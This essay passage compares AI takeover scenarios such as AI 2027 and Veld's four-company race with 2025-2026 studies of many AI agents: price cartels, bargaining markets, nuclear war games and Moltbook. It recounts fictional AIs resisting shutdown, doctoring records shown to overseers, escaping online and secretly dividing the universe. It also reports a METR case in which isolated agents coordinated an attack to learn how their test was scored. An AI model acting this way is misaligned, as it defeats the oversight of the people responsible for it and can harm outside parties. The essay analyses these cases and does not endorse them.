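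In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess, and OpenBrain soon shuts Agent-4 down. The President effectively closes the AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which builds a series of safer models. One of them, Safer-4, has the goals its makers intended. DeepCent-2, whose goals differ from those its makers intended, offers Safer-4 a deal without telling the Chinese government. Safer-4 would get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 would get the rest, including a few extra percent for letting Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government.

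Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 don't trust each other, so together they design Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, along with computer chips that can run nothing else. A public peace treaty gives the United States and China a reason to install the chips. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty.

The first version of Consensus-1 pursues a blend of its designers' goals after they are gone, while the second enforces a boundary between two parties that still have different goals and separate property. Both are joint successors, but the second allows limited coexistence under it, which is compatible with Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

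### Changing over without trust

An appendix to *AI 2027* explains how the handover could work. Both countries replace their chips gradually. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the converted 30% of its own machines as well as everything the other side has.

Suppose that strength depends only on computing power and that each side starts with 1 unit. A side that cheats at the start has even odds, 1 against 1. If it cheats at 30%, it has 0.7 against 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, and its position gets worse with every new chip.

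But in the slowdown ending, the Americans have about five times as much computing power. If they cheated when 30% of the chips had been replaced, they would have 3.5 units against 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and would still be stronger. The two sides would be equal at 40%, with 3 units each, and the Americans would be weaker only after that. Until then this mechanism does little to protect DeepCent-2, even if both sides replace their chips at the same pace, as proposed. China's nuclear weapons, which the calculation leaves out, might protect it better.

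### A race with four companies

*AI 2027* has only two AI systems that matter by the end, and some readers thought this was too few. In a long response to the scenario, Gatlen quotes Alexander's explanation that AI will improve so fast that even a small lead becomes a big gap in ability. Gatlen asks why DeepCent then stays close to OpenBrain while Anthropic and Google DeepMind become irrelevant. DeepCent keeps up partly because China steals OpenBrain's model, but American rivals could presumably learn from OpenBrain too, by hiring its staff or studying its products.

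*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario of about 6,000 words by Steven Veld for AI Futures Project, explores a closer race than *AI 2027* and makes two main changes. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it. Agent-4 also resists attempts to shut it down, which Kokotajlo agrees is more realistic than not resisting, as in *AI 2027*. A fourth company, DeepCent, has a system called Deep-1, built from a stolen copy of the earlier Agent-2.

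| Date in the story | What happens | Reason given | Rival sides left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Four companies race | Each fears falling behind | 4 |
| October | Agent-4 and Deep-1 join forces | Alone, each would be powerless against the US | 3 |
| October | Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph | They want to overtake OpenBrain, which looks unsafe | 2 |
| November | The US sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris | China has taken the lead | 2 |
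| December | Three AIs agree to build Consensus-1 | Neither side can rely on the other to keep a deal | Three AIs under one enforcer |

Agent-4 expects its makers to discover its real goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. If it escaped onto the internet alone, it would have few computers and no allies. DeepCent offers both, along with an innocent explanation. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, secretly agrees to co-operate. To prevent betrayal, the two form what Veld calls a "corporate merger", in which hundreds of thousands of copies of both do DeepCent's work together and neither could seize power alone.

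The arrangement between Agent-4 and Deep-1 is closer to an alliance than a merger. Within weeks, DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4, and the improved Deep-1, now called Deep-2, continues without them. In December, Agent-4 and Deep-2 claim separate shares of the universe.

The human merger is more complete. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the combined company and its chief executive becomes president, but its AI, Neuro-3, gets nothing. Elaris's model, Elara-3, becomes the only flagship. Veld wanted to show an AI fighting for its survival, yet Neuro-3 disappears from the story without resisting. Its makers had tried to correct its goals but couldn't be sure they had succeeded, so it might have had as much reason to object as Agent-4.

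Before shutting Agent-4 down, the US government has it and Elara-3 examine each other, using isolated copies so that they can't conspire. Elara-3 rightly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has doctored its own records, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's records, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The President orders the shutdown anyway, because Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The check narrowly works, and it helps that America has a second system to fall back on.

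Agent-4 escapes, publishes itself online and offers dozens of governments its services as protection against American dominance. Countries without a competing AI of their own are more receptive, and over a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. This creates more copies of Agent-4 without adding a new system to the contest.

### A 10% chance of victory and 75% of space

By late November Agent-4 and Deep-2 have access to drones, missiles and biological weapons, but they estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on getting people to fight one another. Their chance will shrink if they wait, because America's greater computing power will soon put Elara-3 far ahead. This gives them a reason to act at once, which is the commitment problem of a side about to fall behind.

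In December, Iran, one of the countries angry about American AI development, sends drones against an Elaris data centre. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. The two rebels decide they probably can't start a large enough war, so they contact Elara-3 to negotiate. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets Earth and the remaining 25% on behalf of America and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the Chinese government trusts it.

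The weaker side therefore gets three quarters of space. Veld admits that its strength alone would not justify such a large share and gives two reasons for it. Elara-3 is cautious, like the people it represents, and would find the deaths in a war terrible in themselves. The rebels care little about Earth and would gamble everything for a chance at whole galaxies.

A rough calculation shows how strong these reasons must be. Assume that Elara-3 has a 10% chance of losing a war and would otherwise win. If twice as much space were always twice as good, it would accept a quarter only if the harm from a war were as bad for it as losing at least 0.9 − 0.25 = 65% of all space. Even if war did no harm, it would accept if a quarter were worth at least 90% as much to it as the whole. The second condition could hold, because a quarter of the universe, with Earth included, might satisfy nearly everything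 people want, and a 10% risk of losing all of it would then be a poor bet. This also means that the side with ordinary human preferences gives up most of space.

Making enough chips for Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. Meanwhile, the countries switch off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power, and intelligence agencies search for hidden data centres. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. The three AIs are fairly sure it will honour their secret deal. It does, and they separate in later decades.

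### A lack of imagination or a feature of reality

Veld was surprised to end up so close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* after such a different middle. He had first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it enforced a treaty that protected the interests of many nations. Both "ran into various problems", which he doesn't describe. He says he doesn't know whether the result reflects his own lack of imagination or "some genuinely interesting feature of reality", and he notes that he took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*.

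There are good reasons to suspect the first. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, heavily influenced Veld's choices, so the second scenario is hardly an independent result. Veld also says in a note that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and that he followed the version in which it survives, largely because that was easier to model. Forecasters may favour endings they can work out, much as novelists favour exciting ones, and either preference makes the published endings a poor guide to how likely each one is.

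The mergers may reflect a feature of reality, since the AIs in both scenarios face the same problem. They would gain from a deal, but they can't trust each other, and the balance of power is changing too fast for an ordinary treaty. AI Futures Project's *Summary* of *AI 2027* predicts that an international race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender", because the leading country will gain a decisive advantage unless somebody stops it. If that is right, long competition between separate powers isn't stable. Kokotajlo, commenting on Veld's scenario, found the grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He suggested two alternatives, an outright American victory and a third world war, and neither sounds like lasting coexistence.

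Veld's abandoned drafts would be the easiest evidence to obtain. They could show whether the difficulty lies in the situation, because one AI always had a reason to break the treaty, or in the writing, because the plot became too complicated to follow.

A better test would be to give the same starting point to several teams who had never read *AI 2027* and count how many invented a joint successor, though even those teams would probably have seen some of the same films. The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, but entrants have presumably read the original.

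Writers could also change the conditions. If the commitment problem produces Consensus-1, such mergers should be less common in scenarios where AI improves slowly or where inspections are cheap and reliable. If they still turn up as often, habit is the more likely cause. Veld's scenario can't settle which it is, because he kept the timetable of *AI 2027* and thinks events depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Starting with ten systems instead of four would help too. *Plan A* (Larsen 2026), a list of suggestions for further research, calls for a large set of detailed, competing scenarios, which would make such comparisons possible.

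### Whether two systems' values can be combined

Gatlen doubts that the AIs in *AI 2027* could create a joint successor even if both wanted one. Because an AI's values are spread through its whole network, nobody could simply copy them out and mix them with another's. Gatlen gives a 90.1% probability that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy. That precise figure is an intuition, but a year's delay would matter in a story whose outcome is decided within a few months.

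If Agent-5 is much cleverer than DeepCent-2, DeepCent-2 also can't tell whether the design for their successor contains a trick. Gatlen compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay full price for a good one. To cover the risk of a trick, DeepCent-2 might demand so much that Agent-5 would refuse.

Gatlen suggests that Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 might prefer a kind of Russian roulette, which would not require them to combine their values. Suppose a fight would have a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of Agent-5 winning, and a 10% chance of DeepCent-2 winning. They could instead agree to a lottery with an 80% chance of deleting DeepCent-2 and a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5. Each AI's chance of ending up in control would double, to 80% for Agent-5 and 20% for DeepCent-2, and their relative odds would stay at four to one.

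Somebody still has to make sure that the loser is deleted, and Gatlen concedes that no third party is strong enough to do it. A referee that both AIs trusted would be much like Consensus-1, though with only one simple task. The lottery also leaves one system in charge, as a duel would, instead of merging the two.

The objection is strongest against the race ending, in which Consensus-1 has to share the goals of both its designers. In the slowdown ending and in Veld's scenario, it only has to enforce an agreement. *AI 2027* argues that anyone who can make a superintelligence follow a list of rules can make it follow a treaty. That seems fair, but it assumes that the AIs already know how to give a more powerful system the goals they intend. Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 could do this reliably within a month, even for its own successor.

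### Scenarios that keep many systems

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* compares five scenarios, each with two endings, by how fast AI advances and how few developers control the best systems. In "Plateau", useful training data runs short and progress slows by 2026. Smaller, cheaper models then spread, and people run them locally and adapt them to their own languages and communities. Many systems survive because none gets far enough ahead to threaten the others. This slowdown is hard to reconcile with the rapid rise of AI coding agents in early 2026, which Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

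In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its own alternative, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Developers make all their AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments deliberately create "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase, adapted from the Cold War's "mutually assured destruction", suggests that if one side broke the agreement, the other could wreck its data centres.

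These measures are aimed at the conditions that lead to a joint successor in the earlier scenarios. Public research makes a secret lead much harder to build, the ten-year delay gives slower companies time to catch up, and the threat to data centres deters anyone from trying to pull ahead. The plan also tries to keep the whole process reversible, according to an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, whereas handing the world's chips to a single enforcer would be very hard to reverse.

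The plan in *AI 2040* comes close to the idea that Noessel couldn't find on screen, in which people deliberately build superintelligences that balance one another. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a best guess about the future, so it isn't a forecast of coexistence. It does predict that the effects it describes would follow if governments adopted the plan. The same group had twice published a forecast ending in Consensus-1, but it thinks many developers could reach superintelligence together if governments slow everyone down first.

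Having dozens of developers also doesn't prevent their systems from making a private deal, as Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3 do. The plan relies on people being able to see what every company is building and enforce limits on it. Veld's scenario has inspectors in the data centres too, but most of them help install Consensus-1 without knowing about the agreement to divide space.

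## 2025 and 2026: what large numbers of real AI systems do

Real AI systems already compete, trade and conspire in large numbers, though usually for smaller stakes than in fiction. Since 2025, researchers have watched them fix the price of bottled drinks, haggle over a broken bicycle and threaten one another in simulated nuclear crises. Little of this resembles a duel or a merger. An older experiment with much simpler programs shows how a large number of rivals can survive together without anyone planning it.

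### Tierra

Thomas Ray's self-copying programs, the model for the ancestry of Simmons's TechnoCore, ran on a simulated computer called Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes starting it with one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. Its descendants competed for processor time and for memory, which had room for 60,000 instructions. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Random copying mistakes produced the variation that allowed the programs to evolve.

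One such mistake, in a single bit, caused a program to treat a marker in its middle as its end. It therefore copied only its first 45 instructions, which didn't include the part that does the copying. The fragment could still reproduce by using a neighbour's copying routine, because Tierra stopped programs only from overwriting one another, not from running one another's code. These parasites took less computation to copy than their hosts and crowded them out. When hosts became scarce, the parasites could no longer reproduce, and the hosts recovered.

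Some programs of 79 instructions then resisted the parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions overcame their resistance. Other programs took over the parasites' processor time and drove them to extinction. Their descendants shrank to 61 instructions and could reproduce only in groups, until cheater programs of 27 instructions settled between them and exploited the group.

Programs often eliminated their rivals in Tierra, but no kind of program won for good. After 100 million instructions, about a dozen sizes of program coexisted, and the mix of sizes kept changing. In longer runs, one or two sizes dominated for long periods and then lost their position. Two communities died out, probably because the programs had grown too long to copy reliably. With one error per 1,000 instructions copied, a program of 80 instructions copies itself perfectly about 92% of the time, and one of 1,000 instructions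 only about 37%.

Ray also switched off mutation and put 20 sizes of host together. No new sizes could appear, so the number could only fall, as with the piles of wood chips in Resnick's termite project. Eight sizes survived. When he repeated this with one parasite added, 15 of the 20 survived along with the parasite. Exploitation can therefore preserve variety, perhaps by holding back whichever competitor would otherwise take over.

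Tierra had something like the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers lack. Its operating system protected every program's memory, and no program could subvert or disable the reaper. Ray's results show that competing systems can persist together under an enforcer, but not what happens when one competitor is strong enough to become the enforcer.

### Many models and many more copies

The best-known AI systems of 2026 are language models, which companies train on large amounts of text and sell as assistants or as agents that carry out tasks on their own. By late 2026, several companies had models of similar ability, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind. Which model ranks highest depends on the test. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on a test of learning unfamiliar games, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored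 7.8%. In a simulated business contest the same summer, Sol finished slightly ahead of Opus 5.

New model versions replace old ones very quickly, and behavior changes with them. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run imaginary vending-machine businesses, published results for Claude Opus 4.8 at the end of May, Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July. Anthropic had released newer models by December. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than its predecessors had. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a firm that got used to its rival's agent in May could have faced a very different one in June.

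AI systems in fiction usually disappear because an enemy destroys them, whereas companies more often retire commercial models because they have something better to sell.

Each model also runs as many *instances*, or separate copies working at the same time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can spread the cost of training over millions of them. A popular model can therefore bargain with itself, with one instance working for the buyer and another for the seller.

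### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In *conflict*, which includes lawsuits and overfishing as well as war, agents with partly different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

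One example of miscoordination involves drivers clearing a path for an emergency vehicle. Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while copies without the special training failed in only 2 of 40 (5%). Both trained models were trying to let the vehicle through, and each would have pulled over to the correct side in the country whose rules it had learned.

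A duel is an extreme form of conflict, and the partnership of Colossus and Guardian looks like collusion to the governments that built them. Miscoordination, in which well-meaning machines cause harm by making incompatible choices, hardly appears in the famous stories.

### Partners that undercut each other

Collusion on prices is fragile because each seller can gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day while both keep their prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns $14 that day but starts a permanent price war in which each earns $6 a day. Let *δ* be the value a seller puts on a dollar tomorrow compared with a dollar today. Keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − *δ*), and undercutting is worth 14 + 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the price high is worth at least as much when *δ* is 0.5 or more, so only sellers this patient can keep prices high without a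 contract.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning with agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. The agents set prices repeatedly and could see their own sales and profits, but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers made an agent patient or impatient by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

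| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the agents weakened collusion, but a difference in size didn't, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. The result for three agents suggests that an extra competitor doesn't always bring prices down, though stable collusion never developed with five.

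Newcomers can disrupt collusion too. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three remedies for high prices between two agents. A warning in the agents' instructions helped somewhat, and a penalty based on expected legal damages brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random worked best. Garra calls the evidence preliminary, but it fits what happened in Tierra, where new arrivals kept upsetting earlier arrangements.

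Agents that can talk to one another may agree on a price and then cheat. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Andon Labs contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a San Francisco street for a simulated year. They could email one another under false names. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent profit per bottle to be the cheapest on the street.

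In a story, this betrayal might well start the final battle, but all three businesses were still there at the end of the contest. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Partial cooperation can survive a good deal of cheating when no single betrayal is fatal, as it would be for a gunslinger. A vending business that is betrayed loses some sales and can change its price the next morning.

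In its own test, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This plan was neither a duel nor a merger, because the competitor would have remained a separate business, though with very little freedom.

### Who pays and who profits

Each of these agents would normally work for someone. If two pricing agents collude, both owners gain and their customers lose. Yudkowsky's superintelligences, by contrast, cooperate with one another and leave out all of humanity.

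In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees in a week-long market. Each employee had $100 to spend, and nobody could step in once the bargaining began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which a weaker model bargained for some people without their knowledge. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. It sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and the weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals almost equally fair (4.06 for the weaker and 4.05 for the stronger, where 4 is perfectly fair). Telling an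 agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

The participants were volunteers dealing with their colleagues, and every agent came from one company, so a market of strangers might be much harsher. Even so, fiction seldom shows this kind of defeat, in which the loser is satisfied with the outcome.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger but entirely artificial market, with up to 100 agents ordering meals for customers and 300 acting for restaurants. They scored each purchase as *value* × *fit* − *price*, where fit was 1 if the restaurant met every requirement and 0 otherwise. A customer who paid $12 for a meal worth $20 to them gained $8, but lost $12 if the restaurant lacked the outdoor seating they had asked for.

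The best models came close to the ideal result when they saw only well-matched restaurants. But when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4.3% with GPT-4o. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

If the habit persisted, restaurants would do better by answering quickly than by cooking well. The customers' own agents would have caused this, even though nobody in the market wants worse meals. Hammond and colleagues warn more generally about harms that no single AI system causes, including small errors that add up as they pass through a network.

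### Rival models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which three companies' models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played opposing leaders. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides' threats were highly credible, conflict came sooner, although credible threats are supposed to deter it. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw.

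This experiment comes closer than the others to the Cold War background of *Colossus*, and the models behaved worse than Jones's machines, which preferred talking to each other. But the models were playing national leaders, and nobody could be hurt. They had also learned from human writing, which includes many thrillers about nuclear crises, so some of their behavior may imitate fiction. The experiment is better evidence about what these models would advise in a war game than about whether they would fight over interests of their own.

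### Crowds of agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, much as people do on Reddit. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) cites totals from Moltbook's homepage of more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Since there were fewer posts than agents, over a million agents had presumably never written one. Many of the agents also worked as personal assistants or programmers' tools.

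In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, and different communities developed and enforced their own norms. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that a tenth of the posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

It isn't clear whether the posting was meaningfully social or "largely an as-if performance", a question raised in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). People may also have controlled some of the posting, since *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security report that calls Moltbook a network "any human can control". Meta bought the site in March. Moltbook shows that a very large population of agents can form something like customs without a leader, but its agents had almost nothing to take from one another.

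A much more serious case came in July 2026, during a test of several OpenAI models' hacking abilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemingly mainly to find out how the test calculated their scores.

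The agents were not one mind, since each had its own task to pass, but they were not rivals either. A mistake in the test made many of the tasks impossible, which gave the agents a common interest in cheating. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

A film would almost certainly make one agent the ringleader, and there was a candidate. METR found that a single agent organised much of the work and, while active, sent about 10% of all the assignments. The other 90% came from elsewhere. Abbott's narrative of centralized control would hide most of what happened, although a version with no organiser would be wrong too. (METR itself had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warns that they were often unreliable.)

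Shared origins may have helped these agents work together. In the pricing experiments, language models had trouble colluding with a different kind of program that learned prices by trial and error, and prices stayed near the competitive level. But a common origin isn't enough, since the two copies of GPT-3.5 failed to work together when they met on the road.

### What the endings leave out

Stories that end in a duel or a merger usually lack six things that matter in these studies, though some come close to including them.

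| Usually missing | Story that comes closest | What that story still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Partial cooperation | *Excession*, whose Minds deceive colleagues and go on working with them | Trade, since nothing the Minds want is scarce |
| Collusion | *Colossus*, whose machines join against their owners | Victims who never notice |
| Owners and customers | *Neuromancer*, in which a family company owns both AIs | Owners with opposed interests, and any customers |
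| Shared origins | *M3GAN 2.0*, whose rivals share a design | Systems that cooperate because they are alike |
| Turnover | *Person of Interest*, in which Finch discards 42 versions of the Machine | Replacement that continues during the main plot |
| Harm that no system intends | *The Invincible*, whose metal cloud has no plan | Victims who also benefit from the system |

Collusion, undercutting and misunderstanding all need at least two systems, so a plot can't include them once only one is left. Unintended harm is also awkward for a plot, because a hero can destroy Samaritan but not a habit of accepting the first offer. Shutting down the whole market would inconvenience the people who use it to order dinner.

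Customers would also have good reason to dread the kind of victory that cinema audiences cheer. A pricing agent that drove its last competitor out of business could charge them a monopoly price.

### Why today's coexistence may not last

Today's systems depend on companies for computers and electricity, and on users for work. A company can withdraw a model whenever it likes. The survival of several rival models is therefore good evidence about investors, customers and competition law, but much weaker evidence about what the models would do if they controlled their own resources.

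The design of these experiments also determines much of what the agents can do. In *Magentic Marketplace*, an agent could search, send a message, make an offer, pay or check for replies. A restaurant could still use these actions dishonestly, and in some tests the researchers had one spread false warnings of food poisoning at its rivals, or plant fake instructions telling customers' agents to avoid them. But no agent could delete a competitor or seize its computers. The rules guaranteed that all the restaurants would survive, so their survival isn't evidence of how AI agents behave. The nuclear simulation allowed force, and the models used it. In July, hundreds of agents went beyond what their test allowed, though they did so by helping one another.

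Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They think the other two kinds of failure, conflict and collusion, could get worse, because a more capable agent may be better at pursuing a goal that clashes with what people want.

The unnoticed advantage in *Project Deal*, where any extra money went to the employees, could also matter more if agents could keep their profits. An agent that spent its profits on computing power might bargain better each year. Its rivals would then have to choose between fighting now and accepting a worse deal later, which is the problem Fearon describes.
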